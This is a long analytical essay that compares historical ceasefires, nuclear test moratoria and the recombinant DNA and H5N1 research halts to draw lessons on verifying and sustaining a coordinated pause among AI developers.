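A ceasefire works by reciprocity, as Fortna (2004) explains in *Interstate Peacekeeping*. Each side holds its fire as long as the other does, and expects a prompt response if it attacks. This keeps the peace only if both sides gain more from a lasting peace than from a surprise attack, each would notice an attack in time to answer it, and accidents don't lead to repeated retaliation. A pause in AI development has to meet much the same conditions.

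### Truces in the trenches

Some soldiers in the First World War stopped trying to kill each other, without negotiating and against orders. Axelrod's *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* describes these truces using the work of the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions. On quiet parts of the Western Front, battalions of about 1,000 men faced each other for long periods across 100 to 400 yards of open ground.

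The truces often began by accident. In November 1914 both sides seem to have fetched their food after dark at the same hour, and the ration parties found that nobody shot at them. Heavy rain made fighting almost impossible in some places, and the fighting did not always resume when the weather improved. Some units arranged truces by shouting or signalling, but commanders court-martialled soldiers and punished whole battalions, so explicit agreements became rare, while unspoken ones survived. Soldiers could easily have shelled the crowded road behind the enemy's trenches, but the enemy would then have shelled theirs.

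A slowdown among AI developers could begin like this with little antitrust risk, but each developer would have to see that its rivals were holding back as clearly as a soldier could see that nobody was shelling the road.

Soldiers also had to show that they were holding back by choice. German snipers showed their accuracy by firing at cottage walls until they cut a hole. Gunners shelled the same spot at the same time every day. A German soldier recalled that the British "evening gun" fired so punctually at seven that some men crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Senior officers saw such shelling as aggression, but the soldiers opposite understood that the gunners could aim well and were choosing not to hurt anyone.

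A real attack usually brought two or three in return. Axelrod thinks most of these exchanges died out instead of becoming endless feuds, partly because many shots missed. If each side answers every hit with three shots, and one shot in four hits, each hit leads to 0.75 further hits on average, so the first causes about three more before the exchange ends. If half the shots hit, the exchange keeps growing. *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about* (Seiyama, 2018) argues that such controlled retaliation does not fit the usual explanation of the truces as simple tit-for-tat. AI developers could not rely on failed retaliation to end an exchange, because a developer that responded to a breach by training a stronger model would probably succeed.

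Axelrod treats the trenches as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which killing enemy soldiers always helped a battalion in the short run by weakening the force it might have to fight later. Good Authority, a political science site, rejects this reading, as Joanne Gowa did in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book. Soldiers may have had little to gain by shooting, since it risked drawing fire and the enemy could replace its dead. If so, the truces are weaker evidence that rivals can resist a real temptation to cheat.

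Commanders on both sides wanted to end the truces, but from the rear they could not tell which soldiers were shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land. Raids were much harder to fake. Between 10 and 200 men attacked an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the soldiers in it, and they came back with prisoners or casualties. After a raid, neither side knew when or where the revenge would come. Hundreds of raids destroyed the truces, although British commanders had started the raids largely to show their French allies that they were doing their share.

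The soldiers thus answered to commanders who wanted the truces to fail. Researchers at rival AI companies might likewise prefer to slow down while their investors or governments want them to race. The researchers could appear to be working at full speed for a while, but an investor can check whether a new model has come out about as easily as a general could count prisoners.

### The terms of a formal ceasefire

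Written ceasefires replace the soldiers' habits with explicit terms. The table lists the main terms and what might serve the same purpose in an AI pause.

| Term | What can go wrong without it | Possible counterpart in an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Precise start time | One side stops while the other fights on | An hour by which every forbidden training run must end |
| Line that both sides can identify | Small advances that are hard to call a breach | A compute limit that everyone measures in the same way |
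| Separation of forces | Accidental clashes and surprise attacks | Limits on the connections between groups of chips |
| Hotline | One side mistakes an accident for an attack | A named contact who can explain an incident within hours |
| Observers | Each side blames the other | Inspectors and embedded evaluators |
| Joint commission | Every dispute ends in retaliation or goes to the leaders | Engineers from each developer who examine disputed work |
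| Terms for renewal and change | The agreement no longer fits the situation | Review dates, and events that reopen negotiations |

The start time of a ceasefire needs care because both sides may use the hours before it to gain an advantage. Allied and German delegates signed the armistice of 1918 shortly after five in the morning, but it took effect at eleven, and some commanders kept attacking until then.

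Ambiguous wording in a ceasefire causes disputes later. Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, note that one side may read a deadline for withdrawing troops as the day the withdrawal starts, and the other as the day it finishes. The Darfur ceasefire signed in N'Djamena in 2004 even existed in two versions, which *Ceasefires* (2025), a collection of case studies, sets side by side. A promise by AI developers to "stop training in March" would invite the same kind of dispute.

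Armies usually separate by withdrawing from a strip of land. GCSP's *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026) describes these zones as a way to reduce the risk of deliberate and accidental incidents. They also slow a surprise attack, because troops have to cross the empty ground first. PILPG's *Ukraine Drafting Notes* include the option of dividing a zone into tiers with different restrictions. Restricting the connections between groups of chips would similarly slow an AI developer that broke a pause, because it would have to rewire its data centre before starting a large training run.

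A hotline lets one side explain an accident before the other responds. Soldiers in the trenches did this in person. After shells landed during a friendly encounter between British and Saxon troops, a Saxon climbed onto the parapet to apologise and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". A joint commission deals with cases that an apology does not settle. It has members from both sides and no power over either, but it gives leaders an alternative to ignoring a violation or answering it with force. They can lodge a complaint, wait for an investigation and still appear firm at home.

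### Fortna's 48 ceasefires

Good terms may make little difference if armies keep a ceasefire only when they would have stopped fighting anyway. Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist, tested this on ceasefires in wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. Her 48 cases are ceasefires between pairs of countries, including some that collapsed quickly. War resumed in 21 of them before 1998. One Arab-Israeli ceasefire of 1948 failed within three months, while the next lasted for years (Fortna 2003, *Scraps of Paper*).

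Fortna measured the overall strength of each agreement in two ways, one objective and one based on judgement. By both measures, stronger agreements went with a lower risk of another war. Sceptics reply that countries that mean to keep the peace find it easy to sign a strong agreement, so the agreement may just reflect good relations. Fortna therefore controlled for other influences on peace, including how decisively the war ended, how many people it killed, the countries' history of conflict and their relative power. In *Peace Time*, she also finds that states put more effort into agreements where peace is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison would make strong agreements look less effective than they are.

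After controlling for differences between the wars, Fortna estimates that peacekeepers, a term she uses for unarmed monitors as well as armed forces, reduced the risk of another war at any given time by more than 85%. If that risk were 10% a year without them, an 85% reduction would cut the chance of another war within ten years from 65% to 14%. The controls matter because peacekeepers tended to go to wars that had ended in a draw, which are more likely to restart, and never to those in which one side had destroyed the other or replaced its government. Without the controls, peacekeepers appear to make war more likely, since it resumed in more than half of the cases with them and only a fifth of those without.

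Controls can correct only for measured differences, and a government's private determination to keep the peace has not been measured. A better test would need something that affects where peacekeepers go but has no other effect on whether peace lasts, and Fortna could not find anything suitable. The sample is also small, with 48 cases, 19 of them from the Arab-Israeli conflict.

Unarmed monitors reduced the estimated risk by 85%, almost as much as armed peacekeepers (90%), and the size of the mission made no clear difference. Monitors can't stop an army, so they presumably help in other ways. Fortna argues that they act as referees who can distinguish an unprovoked attack from a justified response and tell the rest of the world which it was.

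Charap and colleagues summarise what she found about particular terms:

| Term | What Fortna found |
|---|---|
| Demilitarised zone | Peace almost always lasted if troops were at least 2 km apart, but failed in every case with a partial or limited zone |
| Withdrawal of troops | Peace was unstable after withdrawals to the prewar line, but lasted whenever a side withdrew beyond it |
| Joint commission | Peace tended to last longer |
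| Continuing talks led by a mediator | The risk of another war was higher |
| Specific terms | Peace tended to last longer after longer agreements, which she took to be more specific |
| Formal agreement | Peace tended to last longer than after informal or one-sided ceasefires |
| Measures to build confidence | Too few cases to tell |

The failure of partial zones suggests that half-measures are risky. After the 1965 war between India and Pakistan, troops in some places stood less than 30 yards apart, and fighting resumed. Withdrawing beyond the prewar line may work because a government planning another attack would be reluctant to give up that ground. A developer could send a similar signal by giving up some of the chips it had before the pause, as well as promising not to train larger models. The result for mediators may be misleading, since outsiders probably keep mediating where relations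 are worst.

### Evidence against strong agreements

Other researchers doubt that strong agreements matter so much. *Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen, 2005) used Fortna's data and found that good design does not stop a country from fighting again if it expects a new war to bring better terms. It also found that ceasefires were more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed the two sides to accept them, because the pressure tends to fade and at least one side then no longer likes the bargain. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) reports that earlier studies disagreed about whether pressure shortens peace or has no effect. If companies accepted an AI pause only to please a government, they might abandon it once the government lost interest.

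Charap and colleagues also describe a study by Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter that extended the data to 188 ceasefires between 1914 and 2001. In this larger set, the overall strength of an agreement no longer affected how long peace lasted, but on-site verification and aerial surveillance did. The case for good checks is therefore stronger than the case for elaborate agreements in general.

Suzanne Werner had earlier concluded that wars resume mainly because the balance of power changes after the fighting stops, and Fortna's data also link such changes to renewed war. This suggests that a long AI pause could be hard to sustain, since developers' chips and training methods may improve at different rates during it.

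### Ceasefires in civil wars

Civil wars provide many more cases. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) describes 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, from verbal promises to detailed written agreements. That is about 20 per conflict, so most cannot have ended a war. Many may have had a smaller purpose, such as letting aid through.

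In *Costs and Cover* (2022), Clayton, Nygård and colleagues argue that the two sides are more likely to accept a ceasefire when they are losing more from the fighting, for example because violence is intense. Fighting uses up an army's soldiers and weapons, but AI developers may not suffer any comparable loss before a disaster, and racing earns them money in the meantime.

Whether a ceasefire lasts can also depend on people who took no part in negotiating it. *Muddying the Waters* (Braithwaite and Butcher, 2023) links failures to the make-up of the wider resistance campaign. A rebel leader may be unable to speak for every group on the same side, much as a chief executive may be unable to speak for the company's investors or its government. *Does Flexibility Promote the Implementation of Civil War Ceasefire Agreements* notes that changes of leader, public opinion or relative power often give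 signatories a reason to renege. Terms for renegotiation give them an alternative to leaving the agreement.

A ceasefire may also achieve less than it appears to. In a student paper, Yamada (2026) asks what happens to other kinds of violence when a ceasefire reduces the fighting. Similarly, developers that stopped training could shift their effort to work the pause did not cover.

Enforcement seems to matter more in civil wars than in wars between states. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* reports that negotiation settled 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20% of civil wars. Talks to end civil wars always succeeded when an outsider agreed to enforce the settlement, and usually failed otherwise. One likely reason is that states can keep their armies after a settlement, while rebels who rejoin a state must normally disarm and then can't punish a government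 that breaks its promises.

Paused AI developers are more like states in this respect, because they keep their staff, chips and models and could resume work if a rival cheated. An agreement that made them destroy their models or hand over most of their chips would take away that protection and make an outside enforcer much more necessary.

### The Minsk agreements

The ceasefires in eastern Ukraine had observers, a joint commission and regular high-level talks, but violations continued for years. In 2014, after a revolution removed Ukraine's Russia-friendly president, Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed uprising in the Donbas region. Negotiators agreed on a ceasefire in Minsk that September, but it had collapsed by January. The leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Germany and France reached a second agreement, Minsk-2, on 12 February 2015 after 16 hours of talks.

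Minsk-2, which was about 1,000 words long, called for a ceasefire within three days, the withdrawal of heavy weapons, political reforms and the return of the border to Ukrainian control. The two sides soon disagreed about the order of the military and political steps. Charap and colleagues write that the Minsk agreements left basic matters unclear, including the exact boundaries of the security zone and who was responsible for what.

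The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both countries belonged, had already sent monitors. The mission grew from an authorised 100 monitors to 689 by February 2022, and it reported violations almost every day. But it had no mandate to say who was responsible, so it could not act as the kind of referee Fortna describes. The agreements contained no procedure for judging incidents, no penalty for violations and no way to renegotiate terms that had failed.

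Russian and Ukrainian officers also served together in a joint centre that was supposed to support the ceasefire. They gradually stopped coordinating, and the Russians left in December 2017. In 2016 the two sides agreed to pull their forces apart, starting at three places. At two of these they pulled back for a time but then returned, and at the third they made no progress until 2019. The arrangement ended in February 2022, when Russia recognised the breakaway regions as independent and invaded Ukraine three days later.

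The monitoring was of some use, and Minsk-2 greatly reduced the fighting, though it never stopped it. The lack of penalties was one problem, but Charap and colleagues argue that Russia also had little incentive to comply because the agreements did not directly address the security concerns behind its intervention. Snake Island Institute's *Russia's Strategic Exploitation of Military Pauses in Ukraine* makes the harsher charge that Russia systematically used the ceasefires to rebuild its forces. The institute is Ukrainian and relies partly on a survey of 26 Ukrainian service members, so it gives one side's view. But Chatham House's *How a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire could imperil Ukrainian and European security* (2026) warns that a rushed or poorly defined truce in the present war could give Russia the same opportunity.

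One remedy is to decide on the penalty in advance. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like* proposes sanctions that would take effect automatically if Russia violated a ceasefire. The trigger would need to tolerate minor incidents, because in the Donbas a rule that punished any violation would have applied almost at once. Charap and colleagues also want a future agreement to treat interference with the monitors' sensors as a violation in itself. This rule would be useful for AI developers too, since inspectors could more easily prove that somebody had disabled a power meter than what the chips had been doing.

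The evaluators now working inside AI companies could end up in the same position as the OSCE's monitors. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but there is no agreement on what Anthropic's rivals may do in response.

### How AI developers differ from armies

An army under attack usually knows that a ceasefire has been violated, so the monitors Fortna studied mostly had to establish who had started the shooting. Inspectors of an AI pause would have to detect that a violation had happened at all. Her estimate of how much monitors reduce the risk of war is therefore weak evidence of how well inspectors would protect a pause.

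Inspectors of an AI pause might have fewer places to watch than ceasefire monitors do. The front in the Russia-Ukraine war is about 3,300 km long, and Charap and colleagues calculate that monitoring it at the staffing levels of past missions would take some 330,000 peacekeepers. They recommend drones, balloons and other remote sensors instead. There are far fewer large data centres to watch, and they do not move, but a camera outside one would show much less than a camera above a battlefield.

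The two sides in a war between states know whom they are fighting, and a new army seldom appears during a truce. But the list of frontier AI developers can change within a year. A pause in AI development is therefore more like a ceasefire in a civil war, where a group that never signed can restart the fighting.

A truce seldom lets one side win in secret. An army can use it to rest, dig in and buy weapons, but eventually it has to attack in the open, and its enemy can still shoot back. A developer that broke an AI pause might finish a model that gave it a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. Ceasefire observers can still be useful if they take a week to establish who fired first, but discovering a violation of an AI pause a week later could be too late.

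## Voluntary halts to weapons tests and research

A large nuclear test is hard to hide for even a day because the explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and one in the atmosphere also scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect. The nuclear powers of the 1950s could therefore monitor one another to some extent without inspectors, and they stopped testing for almost three years on the basis of public announcements. Biologists have twice stopped risky experiments without any system for monitoring one another.

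### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The halt would begin on 31 October, when talks on a test ban treaty were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The three countries signed no agreement to stop, and all of them hurried to finish their tests before 31 October. The United States alone held 37 in the last seven weeks.

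The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower announced that these tests freed the United States from its offer but that it would hold off on testing anyway, and the Soviet tests then stopped. If the United States had retaliated by testing again, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

The promises later became looser. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but said it would give notice first. The Soviet government promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. From then on, only the Soviet Union had a conditional commitment not to test, and it eventually broke that commitment.

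Each country could detect the others' large atmospheric tests, but small underground tests were harder to detect. In the summer of 1958, Eastern and Western experts had proposed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they expected to identify underground explosions down to about five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). New American test data then showed that weak explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A later American experiment in a salt dome cut the signal about 70-fold.

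One common formula for hard rock gives the seismic magnitude of an explosion as 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y), where Y is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton explosion therefore registers about 4.5. Magnitude falls by one for each tenfold drop in the signal, so a cavity that muffled the explosion 70-fold would reduce its magnitude to about 2.6. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common for each one-point drop in magnitude, so monitors would have about 70 times as many natural events to rule out.

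The Western powers therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that the visits could lead to spying and reveal that it had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. The negotiators never solved this problem, which Coe and Vaynman also found in other arms talks. The three governments also had not agreed on what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists secretly carried out dozens of experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests.

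France, which had not promised to stop testing, held four tests in the Algerian desert between February 1960 and April 1961. The Soviet government complained that the tests helped France's NATO allies. China might make a similar complaint if American AI developers paused while a developer in an allied country continued.

Relations had also worsened for other reasons. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that a summit in Paris collapsed in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his weapons scientists that tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that this would mostly help the Americans, but Khrushchev overruled him. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September.

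The Soviet Union held more than 50 tests in about nine weeks, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States answered with an underground test after two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet tests began. Other countries could detect a Soviet explosion within hours, but this did not help them notice the preparations. A developer that secretly prepared to restart during an AI pause could gain a similar head start, even if its rivals noticed the new training run on the first day.

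If testing had continued at its average rate from 1953 to 1958, the three countries would have held roughly 110 more tests during the moratorium. After it ended, they held more than 240 in 16 months. In 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On-site inspections were unnecessary because the treaty still allowed underground tests.

### Why the first moratorium held for as long as it did

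Historians disagree about how much pressure there was to break the moratorium. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* says it was fragile from the beginning and that the nuclear-weapons establishments pushed hard to resume testing. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds in the British archives that ministers were very reluctant to resume and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. Both may be right, because Britain could rely on American help, while the superpowers were competing with each other. The rush of tests in 1958 also gave scientists plenty of results to study, so the first months of the halt probably did little to slow their work.

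### The restraint since the 1990s

The second halt has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty has 188 signatories but cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. In the terms used for AI pauses, it is a conditional commitment whose participation threshold gives each of the 44 a veto. The major powers have refrained from testing even though the treaty is not in force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the five older nuclear powers used these tests as a reason to resume. The Soviet Union had used French tests as a reason to end the first halt.

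Better monitoring is one reason. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) provides for 321 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air or sample the air for radioactive material. Explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of seismic waves, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake usually makes two masses of rock slide past each other. The network detected all six North Korean tests, including one of less than a kiloton. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the network is more effective than the treaty's negotiators envisaged. But short-notice inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force.

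The major powers also have less to gain from testing than they had in 1961, when they had been improving their bombs quickly for years. There have now been more than 2,000 test explosions worldwide, over half of them American, and an experienced country learns much less from another one. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. The halt therefore protects the American lead. AI developers look more like the nuclear powers of 1961, because they still gain a great deal from each new generation of models.

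### The test halt in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that this department does not test nuclear weapons, and that later statements by other officials did not settle whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Russia also threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused both Russia and China of testing, which they deny.

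The most specific accusation is that China set off an explosion of about ten tons in June 2020. By the formula above, an explosion that size would register only about magnitude 3, even without muffling. The Arms Control Association says that data from the treaty's network and civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. American scientists have since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to spot muffled tests, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

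The United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites in October, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Chinese officials denied proposing the visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The same article describes a tense event at the United Nations on 8 October. In announcing the event, the American mission had called the norm against testing an "illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". In mid-November a Russian envoy said that Russia would respond if the United States or anyone else resumed testing, according to RT, a Russian state broadcaster. No major power had openly resumed testing by then.

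Restraint is therefore weakest where violations are hardest to detect. The five older nuclear powers agreed that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but seismic stations cannot rule out very small ones. A pause that banned all research into more capable AI would invite the same unprovable accusations of cheating, while a ban on very large training runs would invite fewer.

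### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course she attended, feared the bacteria might spread cancer and urged Berg to drop the plan. Mertz and Berg gave up the experiment.

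*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that two other Californian scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, then built on methods from Berg's laboratory, using material that did not come from viruses. In 1973 they showed that recombined DNA could multiply inside bacteria. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to clone frog DNA without telling Berg beforehand. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technology. Berg's laboratory had stopped alone, and it lost its lead to scientists working nearby.

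The wider halt began on 26 July 1974, when Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The biologists also asked for caution with other animal DNA. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that they kept the list short partly so that more scientists would accept it. The halt was to last until an international conference could assess the dangers, and it did not require a minimum number of laboratories to join.

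Many scientists protested, but the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation is known. The moratorium also applied to open science, not secret weapons work. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the treaty banning biological weapons took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. That treaty had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret weapons programme after ratifying it.

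The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar on the Californian coast. On the last evening a law professor frightened many of the scientists by explaining who might be liable if an experiment hurt somebody. The next day they voted to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, though a few experiments stayed forbidden. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants, and from late 1978 it relaxed them. According to Berg (1995), the overwhelming later view was that the organisms had posed no risk, but the biologists could not have known that in 1974.

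### Disputes over Asilomar

Grace credits informal social pressure for the compliance, since the moratorium had no enforcement. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks such a consensus would be harder to reach today because the field was small then and faced less competition and commercial pressure. Critics emphasise a more selfish motive, keeping outside regulators away. Cohen and Boyer complained that the atmosphere at Asilomar made scientists afraid to vote as they wished. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations.

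Stanford sought commercial rights to gene cloning during the halt, applying for a patent in November 1974. Both named inventors had already signed the letter, and some colleagues were unhappy that the university was claiming the technology while its scientists urged others to go slowly.

The stakes rose when laboratories began competing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the team discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results for about another month, and destroyed them later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Boyer's new company, Genentech, lawfully moved faster by building an artificial insulin gene, because the rules were stricter for genes taken from living things.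 In 1978 its scientists used the artificial gene to make insulin in bacteria.

Grace reports that companies apparently always followed the rules, although nobody required them to. Yi thinks the commercial races give little evidence that the rules controlled the technology. Genentech's insulin supports both views, since the company obeyed the rules by choosing work that the rules did not cover. An AI developer might similarly respond to a limit on large training runs by getting better results from small ones.

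### The influenza moratorium of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold details of the experiments that somebody could use to make a weapon. Other scientists feared an accident.

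On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt. They would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with strains that already did. Research on tracking the virus and developing vaccines could continue. Their promise did not depend on anyone else's, and nobody was assigned to check it. But few laboratories could do such work safely, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Laboratories whose leaders had not signed were free to continue the halted work, but none is widely known to have done so.

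Sixty days was too short to settle the safety rules. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February recommended a longer halt, and the researchers extended it without setting a new end date. The journals published both studies in full in May and June, so the findings that had caused the alarm continued to spread while the laboratories had paused their work.

On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers announced the end of the halt. They said its aims had been met in some countries, but that scientists in the United States, or with American funding, should wait until the American government had set its rules, which it did a month later. The researchers thus accepted that some of them would resume before others. Rival companies would find this much harder to accept, because the first to resume would gain customers as well as results.

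Participants and critics disagreed about the purpose of the halt. In their first letter, the signatories said they needed time to explain the benefits of the research and the precautions they took. Critics wanted an independent judgement of whether anyone should do the experiments at all, and objected that the people who wanted to do them had decided when to stop and restart. The halt may have held because the researchers took the danger seriously. They also had little to lose by waiting, since the two main studies were already complete, and they risked a good deal if they offended the NIH, which had helped to pay for both.

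In October 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, the American government, which had funded the researchers, stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. That halt lasted until December 2017, about three times as long as the researchers' own.

### What the researchers had that companies may lack

| | Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Influenza, 2012–2013 |
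|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stopped** | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | The five older nuclear powers | Molecular biologists worldwide | 39 researchers at first |
| **Condition** | That the other side stopped; looser from 1960 | Separate promises, and a treaty not in force | None, until a conference | None, for 60 days and then open-ended |
| **Who could check** | Each government, except for small underground tests | A global network, except for very small tests | Colleagues, informally | Colleagues and funders, informally |
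| **Who stayed out** | France | India, Pakistan and North Korea | No known laboratory | Anyone who had not signed |
| **What ended it** | Soviet tests in September 1961 | Still holding, under strain | A vote for safety rules | An announcement by the researchers |
| **What followed** | More than 240 tests in 16 months | Threats to resume | Looser rules and a commercial race | New American rules, then a funding halt |

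Both groups of biologists depended on funders that could punish a breach with little loss to themselves. The NIH could refuse a violator's next grant and give the money to somebody else. AI companies, by contrast, have many investors, who might profit if their company cheated successfully.

Journals mattered because scientists earn credit by publishing. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have struggled to publish the result without revealing the breach, and an unpublished result did little for a career. An AI developer, however, can benefit greatly from a secret model by using it to write code or design the next model.

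Scientists with other projects could also tolerate a delay of seven months or a year, especially if their competitors were waiting too. A frontier developer that pauses still has to pay for data centres and satisfy investors. It could keep selling its existing models, but it would have less use for the employees and chips reserved for training.
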